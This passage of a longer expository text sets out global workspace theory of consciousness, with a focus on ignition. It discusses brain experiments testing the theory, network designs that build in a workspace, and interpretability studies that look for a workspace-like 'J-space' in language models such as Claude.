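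Many people feel that such an account leaves out the person who is conscious. Jerry Fodor complained in 1998 that if a community of computers lived in his head, someone had better be in charge of it, and it had better be him. Dennett replies that the processes already do the work Fodor wanted for himself. If they collectively remember the light, talk about it and decide what to do, there is nothing left for another member to do. On his view, the person is the whole organization. This answers the demand for an inner viewer, but it will not persuade those who think that a complete account of access would still omit subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect that worry to fade as the details become clearer.

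### All or nothing at the threshold of hearing

The theory predicts that a content either enters the workspace or doesn't. The two-unit loop from earlier behaves differently, because it always settles at twice its input and so responds in proportion. A single unit can show something like ignition if its feedback has a threshold:

x(t+1) = s + 2 if x(t) ≥ 1, and x(t+1) = s otherwise

Here s is the input, and x starts at 0. If s is 0.9, the unit rises to 0.9 and stays there. If s is 1.1, the unit rises to 1.1 and then jumps to 3.1. If the input then stops, the unit falls to 0 in the first case, but in the second it falls only to 2 and stays there until something else turns it off.

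Now suppose that noise randomly adds 0.1 to the input or subtracts 0.1 from it on each trial. The table gives the two values at which each system can settle.

| Average input | Two-unit loop | Unit with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 or 1.2 | 0.4 or 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 or 2.2 | 0.9 or 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 or 3.2 | 3.4 or 3.6 |

The loop's values are always 0.4 apart. The threshold unit's values are close together for weak and strong inputs but far apart for an input at the threshold. Researchers can look for the same pattern in a brain by playing one faint sound many times and measuring how much the responses vary.

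Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, played 20 people spoken vowels hidden in continuous noise at five levels of loudness and recorded electrical activity at the scalp. In one session, people identified each vowel and rated how well they had heard it. Near the threshold of hearing, the ratings fell into two groups, one around zero and another above the middle of the scale.

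For about the first 250 milliseconds, louder vowels produced stronger activity, sometimes disproportionately stronger, but the responses at each loudness level formed a single group. From about 250 to 700 milliseconds, the same vowel near the threshold produced high activity on some trials and low activity on others. Sergent and colleagues could use this difference to predict fairly well whether someone would report hearing the vowel, even though they had not used reports to fit their model.

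The all-or-nothing response might have come from deciding what to report, so in another session people heard the same sounds without a task. The P300, a brain wave that some had taken for a sign of conscious access, disappeared, but the late activity remained and still split into high and low responses. When occasionally asked on screen what was on their mind, people chose the sound 19 percent of the time, and the preceding brain activity helped predict when they would. The method still relies on reports to show what the activity means, but people could not have been preparing a report after every sound.

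Sergent and colleagues suggest that without a task, a sound enters a "global playground", where several brain areas share information about it for a few hundred milliseconds for no particular purpose, and that a task also engages decision-making processes. If so, information can be broadcast without being put to its usual uses. But they acknowledge that the apparent activity at the front of the brain in the passive session could be a measurement error, and that all the late activity might come from the temporal lobes, near the areas that process sound. In that case, the experiment would show sustained all-or-nothing activity but not a global broadcast.

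The timing doesn't settle the argument over color phi either. If people become conscious of the red spot 250 to 300 milliseconds after it appears, the green spot has already been on the screen for 50 to 100 milliseconds. The brain may have just begun to register it, so the Stalinesque story is slightly more plausible than on Lamme's theory. Ignition gives researchers a sharper onset to measure than Dennett and Kinsbourne expected, but a broadcast takes time to travel, so its content doesn't reach every system that uses it at the same instant.

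### Looking for the workspace with 256 participants

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the Cogitate consortium, in which supporters of the workspace theory and of IIT agreed on predictions in advance and neutral researchers tested them. The 256 participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for a few specific targets. The researchers used brain scanners and magnetic sensors, and in 34 people with epilepsy they recorded from electrodes inside the skull.

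The most distinctive prediction was that the workspace should update when a blank screen replaces a picture, because what the person sees has changed. Supporters predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared and another after it vanished. In between, they expected the brain to hold the content without sustained activity.

Many prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis could detect the pair, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. A further search found one prefrontal electrode with responses at both times, but they came earlier than predicted.

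The workspace should also hold the content that a person is conscious of. A decoder distinguished faces from objects about 70 percent of the time using prefrontal activity recorded inside the skull, and over 95 percent of the time using activity from areas at the back of the brain. But the researchers found no sign in the prefrontal cortex of which face or object people saw. They also could not use the scanner or electrode data to decode which way a face was pointing. Data from the magnetic sensors gave 35 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 33, and even that small difference could have come from signals leaking from other areas.

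Evidence for a connection between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex was mixed. The researchers' planned measure didn't support the theory, but with an exploratory measure they found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and areas selective for faces or objects, at about the predicted time. IIT did no better overall, since they didn't find the sustained synchronization at the back of the brain that it predicted.

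The defenders' reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, emphasizes that, as the theory predicted, pictures caused ignition soon after they appeared, regardless of how long they lasted or whether they mattered to the task. It also objects that participants could see every picture, so the experiment couldn't test the theory's central claim, which is about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

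This is a fair limit on what the experiment could refute. But it doesn't explain why the blank screen produced no response, when the theory's own supporters had predicted one. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later assessment, likewise concludes that insensitive methods can't explain the missing response. A defender could say that the blank screen never entered the workspace because nobody attended to it, but then people would have been unaware that the picture had gone, which is hard to believe.

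In Mudrik and colleagues, Dehaene says that the workspace extends beyond the prefrontal cortex, and complains that people often overlook this. But he also says that any conscious content should be represented in both the prefrontal cortex and related areas, down to fine visual detail if the person attends to it, so defenders can't use the workspace's wider extent to dismiss the missing details. A better defense is that the electrodes measured the combined activity of many neurons and might have missed a code carried by a few. In a lecture, Dehaene (2026) cited recordings from individual prefrontal neurons in animals whose perception alternated between upward and downward motion. The neurons' activity changed with the perceived direction, which the researchers inferred from eye movements without asking for a report. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information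 theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

The predicted silent period also affects which step counts as the hand-off. A person looking at a picture for 1.5 seconds sees it the whole time, but the theory predicts that ignition ends long before then. Its supporters must therefore count a content as conscious while the brain stores it silently, ready for use. This fits the view that consciousness is availability. It is harder to combine with Dennett's view that a content must be exerting an influence to be conscious, unless the first burst's influence lasts until the next burst.

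### What a network would need

An ordinary convolutional network has nothing like this hand-off, because each layer passes on all its results. To have a workspace, the network would need a store too small to hold everything at once, a rule for selecting what enters it, and connections from the store back to the layers that do the processing. It would also need several processes with different jobs, because a single chain of layers has no separate processes to receive the broadcast.

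VanRullen and Kanai describe a design with all of these. They start with separate networks, or modules, for tasks such as vision, language and movement. Each module represents its input as a list of numbers. The workspace has its own list, which is much shorter than the modules' lists combined. With four modules of 500 numbers each, for example, the workspace might have 600 numbers instead of 2,000.

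The proposed entry rule uses attention, a method borrowed from language models. The workspace sends out a query, a set of numbers that reflects the current task, and each module produces a key. The better a key matches the query, the more likely its module is to gain access to the workspace. A loud noise or other striking input would produce a "master key" that gives its module access whatever the query is.

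Once a module has access, the workspace copies its representation and translates it into the format of every other module. Training would teach the network to translate without losing information, for instance by turning a picture of a tiger into words and back into the original picture. The translations also affect the shared store, which changes the translations again, and VanRullen and Kanai think this reverberation may be ignition. They think whether such a network would have subjective experience depends on which measure of consciousness one adopts.

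Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built a simpler workspace into working networks. They call the processes specialists and divide the store into a few slots. At each stage, the specialists first write to the slots:

M ← softmax( (M·W₁)(R·W₂)ᵀ / √d ) · R·W₃

M contains the current contents of the slots, one per row, and R the states of the specialists. The W's are weights that the network learns. M·W₁ gives the queries and R·W₂ the keys, so their product is a score for how well each specialist suits each slot. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns each slot's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. (The full design also uses gates that control how much of a slot's old content to keep.)

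Suppose a convolutional network has three branches, which recognize objects, read text and detect motion, and the workspace has one slot. If the branches' scores are 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If their outputs are 8, 2 and 1, the slot receives about 7.0, most of it from the object branch. Goyal and colleagues also use a stricter rule that admits only the k specialists with the highest scores. With k set to 1, the slot would receive only the object branch's 8.

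Then every specialist reads from the slots:

hₖ ← hₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼ·vⱼ

Here hₖ is the state of specialist k, vⱼ is the content slot j provides, and sₖⱼ is the share of its attention that the specialist gives to that slot. Each specialist's own queries determine its shares, which add up to 1. The example has only one slot, so all three branches receive its content in full. The text branch can now use the object branch's finding that the picture contains a stop sign, which might change how it reads a blurry word.

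A store of this kind reduces computation as well as forcing a choice. If 100 specialists all exchanged information directly, the network would need 10,000 comparisons at each stage. With eight slots, it needs 800 to write to the store and 800 to read from it.

The equations provide selection and receipt but not quite ignition. If two branches' scores change from 1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 1, their softmax weights only change from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.52. The stricter rule switches abruptly from one branch to the other, but an abrupt switch is not self-sustaining activity. Because a slot's current content shapes its next query, a trained network might learn to keep content there, but the design doesn't require it to.

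An engineer can say exactly when a content enters a slot, which nobody can yet do for a brain. Entering the slot does not show that the content becomes conscious at that point. If the engineer deleted the reading step, the slot would fill just as before, but the branches would behave as if it were empty. The slot matters only because of what the branches do with its content, which is just multiplication and addition.

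The connections back to the processing layers need not form a loop in the wiring. Goyal and colleagues also put their workspace into transformers, where each stage is a new layer. A specialist writes to the workspace at one layer and the others read from it before the next, so signals only move forward. This resembles an unrolled loop. For a theory that defines consciousness by what a system does with information, the difference in wiring should not matter.

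### Why feedback between visual layers is not enough

In Ernst and colleagues' digit network, the second layer sends feedback to an earlier layer without selecting what to send. It sends back whatever it computes for every position in the image, and no capacity limit forces it to leave anything out. The only other part that uses its results is the output that names the digit, so the feedback changes the early layer's activity without giving any new kind of process access to what the network has found.

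The workspace theory treats brains the same way. According to Mudrik and colleagues, even strong activity is unconscious under this theory if it stays within local interactions among sensory areas and doesn't trigger ignition. Lamme's theory implies that such interactions can already be experiences, so a network with visual feedback and no workspace would meet his basic condition but not Dehaene's.

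An engineer could gradually make the digit network more like a global workspace. Units for "2" and "5" could suppress each other until only one stayed active, which would provide selection. A threshold like the one in the single-unit example would make that unit's activity sustain itself. The result would still go only to processes that help name the digit. The engineer could then add a module that says the number aloud, another that remembers it and another that adds it to the previous one. VanRullen and Kanai leave open how many modules must share information before this counts as a global workspace, so there may be no exact point at which the digit network would acquire one.

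## Looking for a hand-off inside trained models

An engineer who builds a workspace into a network decides where the hand-off will be, but training could also produce a hand-off that nobody designed. In 2026, several groups looked for one in language models, where they could read any internal number and change it to see how that affected the answers.

### A shared vector and no way back

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it:

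new vector = old vector + what attention brings from this and earlier tokens + what the layer computes from this token's vector

In AlexNet, a layer receives only the previous layer's output, whereas in a transformer, layer 60 can still use a result that layer 20 added to the vector. A convolutional filter also always combines a cell with the same neighbors, while attention gives the most weight to the tokens whose contents best match a query computed from the current token, however far back they are.

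Within one pass, signals never travel from later layers to earlier ones. Layer 60 can't directly affect layer 20 even at the next token, because layer 20 only has access to the earlier tokens' vectors as they were at that same depth. Later layers can influence earlier ones only through the output, when the model produces a token that is added to the input and processed from the first layer.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

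In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mostly concerns the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal representations that the model could put into words if a question called for it, whether or not it was about to do so.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For every layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

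J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the vector at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's vector for the same token or a later one. The average runs over all such pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts. To read a vector, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the steps that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for each word:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W · norm( J_ℓ · h_ℓ ) )

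W is the model's own table for converting vectors to word scores, and norm rescales the vector first.

Because the lens averages over prompts, it favors patterns that generally dispose the model to say a word over patterns that happen to lead to that word in one context. Suppose that, across 1,000 prompts, strengthening one pattern raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in every prompt, while strengthening another raises it by 5 in only one. The averages are 0.5 and 0.005, so the lens associates "spider" with the first pattern.

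This method gives each word in the vocabulary a direction, and only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that can be built from so few directions. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activity.

In one test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the lens showed "orange" at a range of layers, although nothing about fruit appeared in the output. In the last few layers it showed "edly", the next token. In general, if the model's depth runs from 0 to 100, the lens showed mostly noise before about layer 38, then topics, plans and intermediate results until about layer 92, and the next token after that. The topics, plans and intermediate results could start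 before layer 38, since the lens may work badly in the early layers.

So far, the lens is only another decoder, and a decoder can recover information that a network doesn't use.

### Swapping Spanish for French

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model used these representations by swapping one for another. If a vector contains 5 units of the "Spanish" direction and 1 of the "French" direction, the swap leaves it with 1 unit of "Spanish" and 5 of "French" and changes nothing else.

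They gave the model passages in Spanish with different tasks, and made the swap while it processed the question.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
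| Say whether the passage changes language partway | yes | yes |

The swap changed the language the model named and its answers about authors, greetings and money, so several different computations depend on the same small part of the vector. The model therefore uses this content for more than report. After the swap, the model still wrote in Spanish, so it must also represent the language somewhere else. Across eight passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task, including tasks that the swap didn't affect.

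Some information enters the J-space only when a task calls for it. To break lines at the right width, the model has to track how many characters each line contains, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear in the lens. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke its lines.

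The broadcast often fails. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across sixteen kinds of question, the model gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space, such as small numbers.

They also tested whether the J-space had a special role or any representation of the concept would work as well. For questions with an unstated middle step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, they estimated the model's whole representation of the missing concept and split it in two. The part inside the J-space was only about 10 to 15 percent of the whole, but swapping it redirected 61 percent of answers. Swapping the much larger remainder redirected 28 percent, and only 6 percent when they stopped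 the change from spreading into the J-space. If the remainder had worked just as well by itself, the J-space would have been one copy among many and a poor candidate for a hand-off.

### What reads the J-space

The later layers receive a vector, to which they apply multiplication, addition and fixed functions. Only the researchers, using the lens, see the word "French". Gurnee and colleagues found that through the middle of the model, the next layer amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. They also found a small group of attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, that were unusually good at copying J-space content. In a separate experiment, they inserted a concept such as "lightning" into the model's activity and asked the model whether it detected anything. The model named the concept in 54 percent of trials, but in only 9 percent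 after they switched off the best 1 percent of these heads. Switching off the same number of random heads caused no such drop.

This is good evidence of a hand-off without a viewer. The model can get from "French" to "Bonjour" without any part that sees a French text, since every step is arithmetic. But knowing the arithmetic doesn't explain how the model does this. Dennett asked that an explanation break a task down into jobs as simple as finding the larger of two numbers, and nobody has yet done that for the step from "French" to "Bonjour".

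The hand-off also doesn't happen at a single layer. When Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. Both 21 and 42 became available to later layers before the calculation was finished.

The same content can do different jobs at different depths. Dehaene and Naccache describe a test in which a passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and the model had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space's range barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it name France about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing it from the late part made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. So a single content has several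 hand-offs, as in the multiple drafts model, but they all use a common format, as the workspace theory would suggest.

### Depth standing in for time

Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote their assessment at Anthropic's invitation, called the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. Their praise is informed but not independent, because they helped create the theory that the discovery seems to support, and some of the experiments came out of their discussions with the Anthropic team.

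Gurnee and colleagues see several parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace. People can report what they are conscious of, and the researchers used reportability to find the J-space. It holds a small selection of what the model represents, many parts of the network can use that selection, and routine work goes on without it. They also compare the selection's wide influence to Dennett's idea of "clout".

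They were less sure about ignition, the sudden, self-sustaining entry of content into the workspace. After their first draft, the Anthropic team added an experiment in which they mixed the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, activity shifted in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it settled close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. Measurements that didn't use the lens showed this too.

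A chain of layers can produce such a switch without feedback. Suppose that each layer triples a value's distance from 0.5, with limits at 0 and 1. A mixture that is 52 percent France and one that is 48 percent France then develop like this:

| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% France | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 48% France | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0 |

One unit that fed its output back to itself for three steps would produce the same numbers. In this sense, successive layers can replace repeated steps in time. Dehaene and Naccache note that other researchers have compared a transformer's successive layers to a recurrent network.

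The mixing experiment shows that one content prevails over another, but ignition also requires that a weak stimulus fail to enter at all. The experiment couldn't test this because its mixtures always contained either one country at full strength or two partial ones that added up to full strength. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed a more direct test: show a model with vision the same image at many levels of contrast. If there is ignition, early layers should respond more strongly as contrast rises, while the J-space should stay nearly inactive up to some threshold and then switch on. At the threshold, it should switch on in only some runs.

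Capacity was another concern, since 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. Later tests with lists of words made the difference look smaller. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had already read were in the J-space at any time, and one or two in any single layer. When the list was 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the J-space after the model had read only the first few. The 25 directions therefore seem closer to representing one topic than 25 separate thoughts.

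The lack of recurrence is harder to dismiss. A transformer does nothing until it receives input, whereas a brain has spontaneous activity even at rest, and sleep and anesthesia change that activity in characteristic ways. A transformer's depth is also fixed, so it uses the same number of layers for hard and easy problems.

A language model can, however, write down its steps and read them back, which gives it a loop through its own output. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that this loop can substitute for the J-space. When they suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, the model did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer directly. With those directions still suppressed, it did considerably better if it could write out its working first. If a theory requires physical feedback, neither depth nor written notes would be an adequate substitute,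 as the dispute over the unfolding argument showed.

### Descriptions of experience

The J-space also affects how Claude models describe experience. Gurnee and colleagues asked three of them to narrate their stream of consciousness, and the models normally used the language of thinking and feeling. When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space directions in part of the middle band, the models still wrote fluently, but their writing was more detached and mechanical.

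The same thing happened when the models described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. Nobody thinks the imagined person lost an experience, so the result is better evidence that the J-space helps the models use experiential language about anyone than that the researchers switched off an experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Anthropic writes in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that none of this work settles whether Claude feels anything.

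Dehaene and Naccache separate access from experience less sharply, because they think a full account of access would leave nothing else to explain. Other theories lead to different conclusions about the same model. *From cacophony to hierarchy* combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in various theories to calculate the probability that the system has the capacity for consciousness. For current language models, the results range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. That range reflects disagreement about which features matter at least as much as disagreement about the models.

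### How suddenly information appears

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tried to measure ignition in twelve models. Nine were ordinary feedforward transformers. One was Huginn, a transformer that runs the same block of layers repeatedly. The other two were versions of Mamba, a state-space model, which carries a running summary from token to token instead of using attention to look back.

Rahbar trained a linear decoder on each layer to answer questions about the input, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. The accuracy of the decoders usually rises with depth, and Rahbar fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

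accuracy(ℓ) = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ₀ is the layer at which accuracy is halfway through its rise, and β, the Ignition Index, is the steepness of that rise. In many fits β reached Rahbar's limit of 300, so the table also gives averages without those fits.

| Models | Average β | Average β without fits at the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward transformers | 130.0 | 77.2 |
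| Huginn, from layer to layer | 111.0 | 56.8 |
| Mamba | 68.7 | 36.4 |

Huginn scored no higher than the feedforward transformers despite its loops, and Mamba, which has no attention, scored much lower. Rahbar concluded that broadcasting information through attention matters more for ignition than recurrence does. The decoders probably didn't create the effect, since the average fell from 113.1 to 11.8 when Rahbar shuffled the labels.

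The comparison doesn't separate attention from recurrence very well. Huginn has both, and Mamba's running summary is a form of recurrence. When Rahbar measured Huginn from one repetition of its block to the next, instead of from layer to layer, it scored 234.8, higher than any feedforward model's average. Individual models' scores also overlapped, with the smaller Mamba's 111.5 exceeding the scores of two feedforward transformers.

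A more basic problem is that the index measures how suddenly information becomes readable from layer to layer, whereas ignition is a sudden change as a *stimulus* gets stronger. In the five-pixel network, no linear decoder can tell without error from the pixels whether a row contains a left edge, but one can from the rectified row. The decoder's accuracy therefore jumps at a single step, although the network has no workspace and broadcasts nothing.

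The scale is also hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, accuracy makes most of its rise within 4.39/β layers. That is about 0.03 of a layer for a β of 130 and about 0.06 for 68.7. Since a network has no fractions of layers, both values describe a jump from one layer to the next. Differences between averages this high may reflect how often such jumps occur more than how sharp they are.

Rahbar did vary the strength of the input, by hiding some of its tokens. Rahbar predicted from workspace theory that stronger input would make the rise steeper, but several models had their steepest rises when most of the input was hidden. The prediction that larger models would score higher also failed. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a difference in how transformers and Mamba organize information than for something like ignition in either. Rahbar also says that the index doesn't measure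 consciousness.

### Asking about one object in a picture

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to nine models that accept both images and text. In each model, one network processes patches of the image, a connector converts the results, and a language model combines them with the question.

A workspace should select what the current task needs. To test this, Huang and Wang wrote three questions about each of 100 photographs, each asking for a different object without naming it. They counted a success if the requested object ranked above the other two in the lens for all three questions at the same layer, so a ranking that stayed the same whatever the question would not count. In the model they studied most closely, successes were close to zero in the early layers of the language model and rose sharply in its middle band. The questions themselves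 could have given the objects away, so they repeated them with a plain gray image instead of the photographs, and successes rose much less.

In one picture, a blue cup stood to the left of a yellow book. A question about the object on the left made "cup" more readable than "book". Through much of the middle band, it also made "blue" more readable than a question about the object on the right did. Neither question asked about color, so selecting an object seems to make some of its other features more readable too.

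This experiment doesn't run the test that Dehaene and Naccache proposed. It compares a photograph with a gray image, the two ends of a contrast scale, so its result would look the same whether the response in between rose smoothly or jumped at a threshold.

Huang and Wang also showed a model a Canadian flag and swapped its direction for "Canada" with the one for "Australia". The model then named the country as "Australia" but still gave the capital as "Ottawa". When they replaced a larger set of directions, including those for "Canadian" and "maple", it gave the capital as "Canberra". The part of a representation that determines what a model calls something may therefore be smaller than the part it uses to reason about it. If so, a lens that relies on single words will miss some of what the model hands off.

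Even swapping the larger sets didn't change every answer. In a test with an Irish flag and a swap to Tunisia, four of six answers changed to the Tunisian ones, including the capital and the currency, but the internet domain and telephone code did not.

The strongest evidence against a single route came from testing whether the model needed the country directions. Restoring these directions to a model that saw only a gray image recovered the right capital in about 85 percent of cases. But only 15 percent of cases passed both this test and the reverse one, in which removing the directions from a model that saw the flag made its answer wrong. Without the directions, the model could usually find the capital in some other way.

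### Whether the reader does any work

A network can have a workspace without using it as the theory requires. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model whose modules could communicate only through a workspace. One module had information about who held each object, and another had information about where each person was. Answering "Where is the football?" required both.

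A correct answer doesn't show how the modules divided the work. The first module might send the holder's name, which the second looks up in its own memory, or it might send the answer itself, which the second only passes on. Cutting the connection would ruin the answer in both cases.

He and Wu solved this by transplanting a message from another input. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the other, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. Each way of using the transplanted message then leads to a different answer.

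| What the second module does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | the room |
| Passes on the answer it contains | the kitchen |
| Looks up the person it names | the hospital |

The model gave the equivalent of "the hospital" in 1,990 of 2,048 cases. He and Wu also found that the message worked by changing which record the second module looked up. When they restored the module's original lookup but left the transplanted message in place, the original output returned in all but one case. The module uses the message to look up a record in its own memory, which it can do without seeing either Bill or the football.

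Other models with a workspace failed the test. In one design, a single module could read all the facts, and blocking the broadcast still left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. He and Wu also trained two models that differed only in their training data. Both answered nearly every question with the workspace and failed without it, but one looked up the person and the other passed on a finished answer. Neither model needs a viewer. The second, however, worked out the answer before the broadcast, so its workspace only delivered it.

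The test can also detect a hand-off that a model doesn't need. He and Wu gave two models a second connection between the modules. When they then blocked the workspace, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. But a transplanted message changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones that required a lookup, which suggests that the models were still using the workspace. Similarly, Huang and Wang's model still named the right capital after they removed the country directions, but it may have used those directions until then and switched to another route.

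He and Wu suggest testing Gurnee and colleagues' J-space next. The swap from France to China is already a partial test. The direction for "China" is an average over many contexts, so it can't contain the answer to a particular question, and the model had to supply "Beijing" or "Asia" depending on the question. A stricter test would take the J-space content from a run on "most people in China speak" and insert it into a run on "the capital of France is". The output would be "Paris" if the model ignored the content, "Chinese" if it passed on a finished answer, and "Beijing" if it combined the content with its own knowledge.
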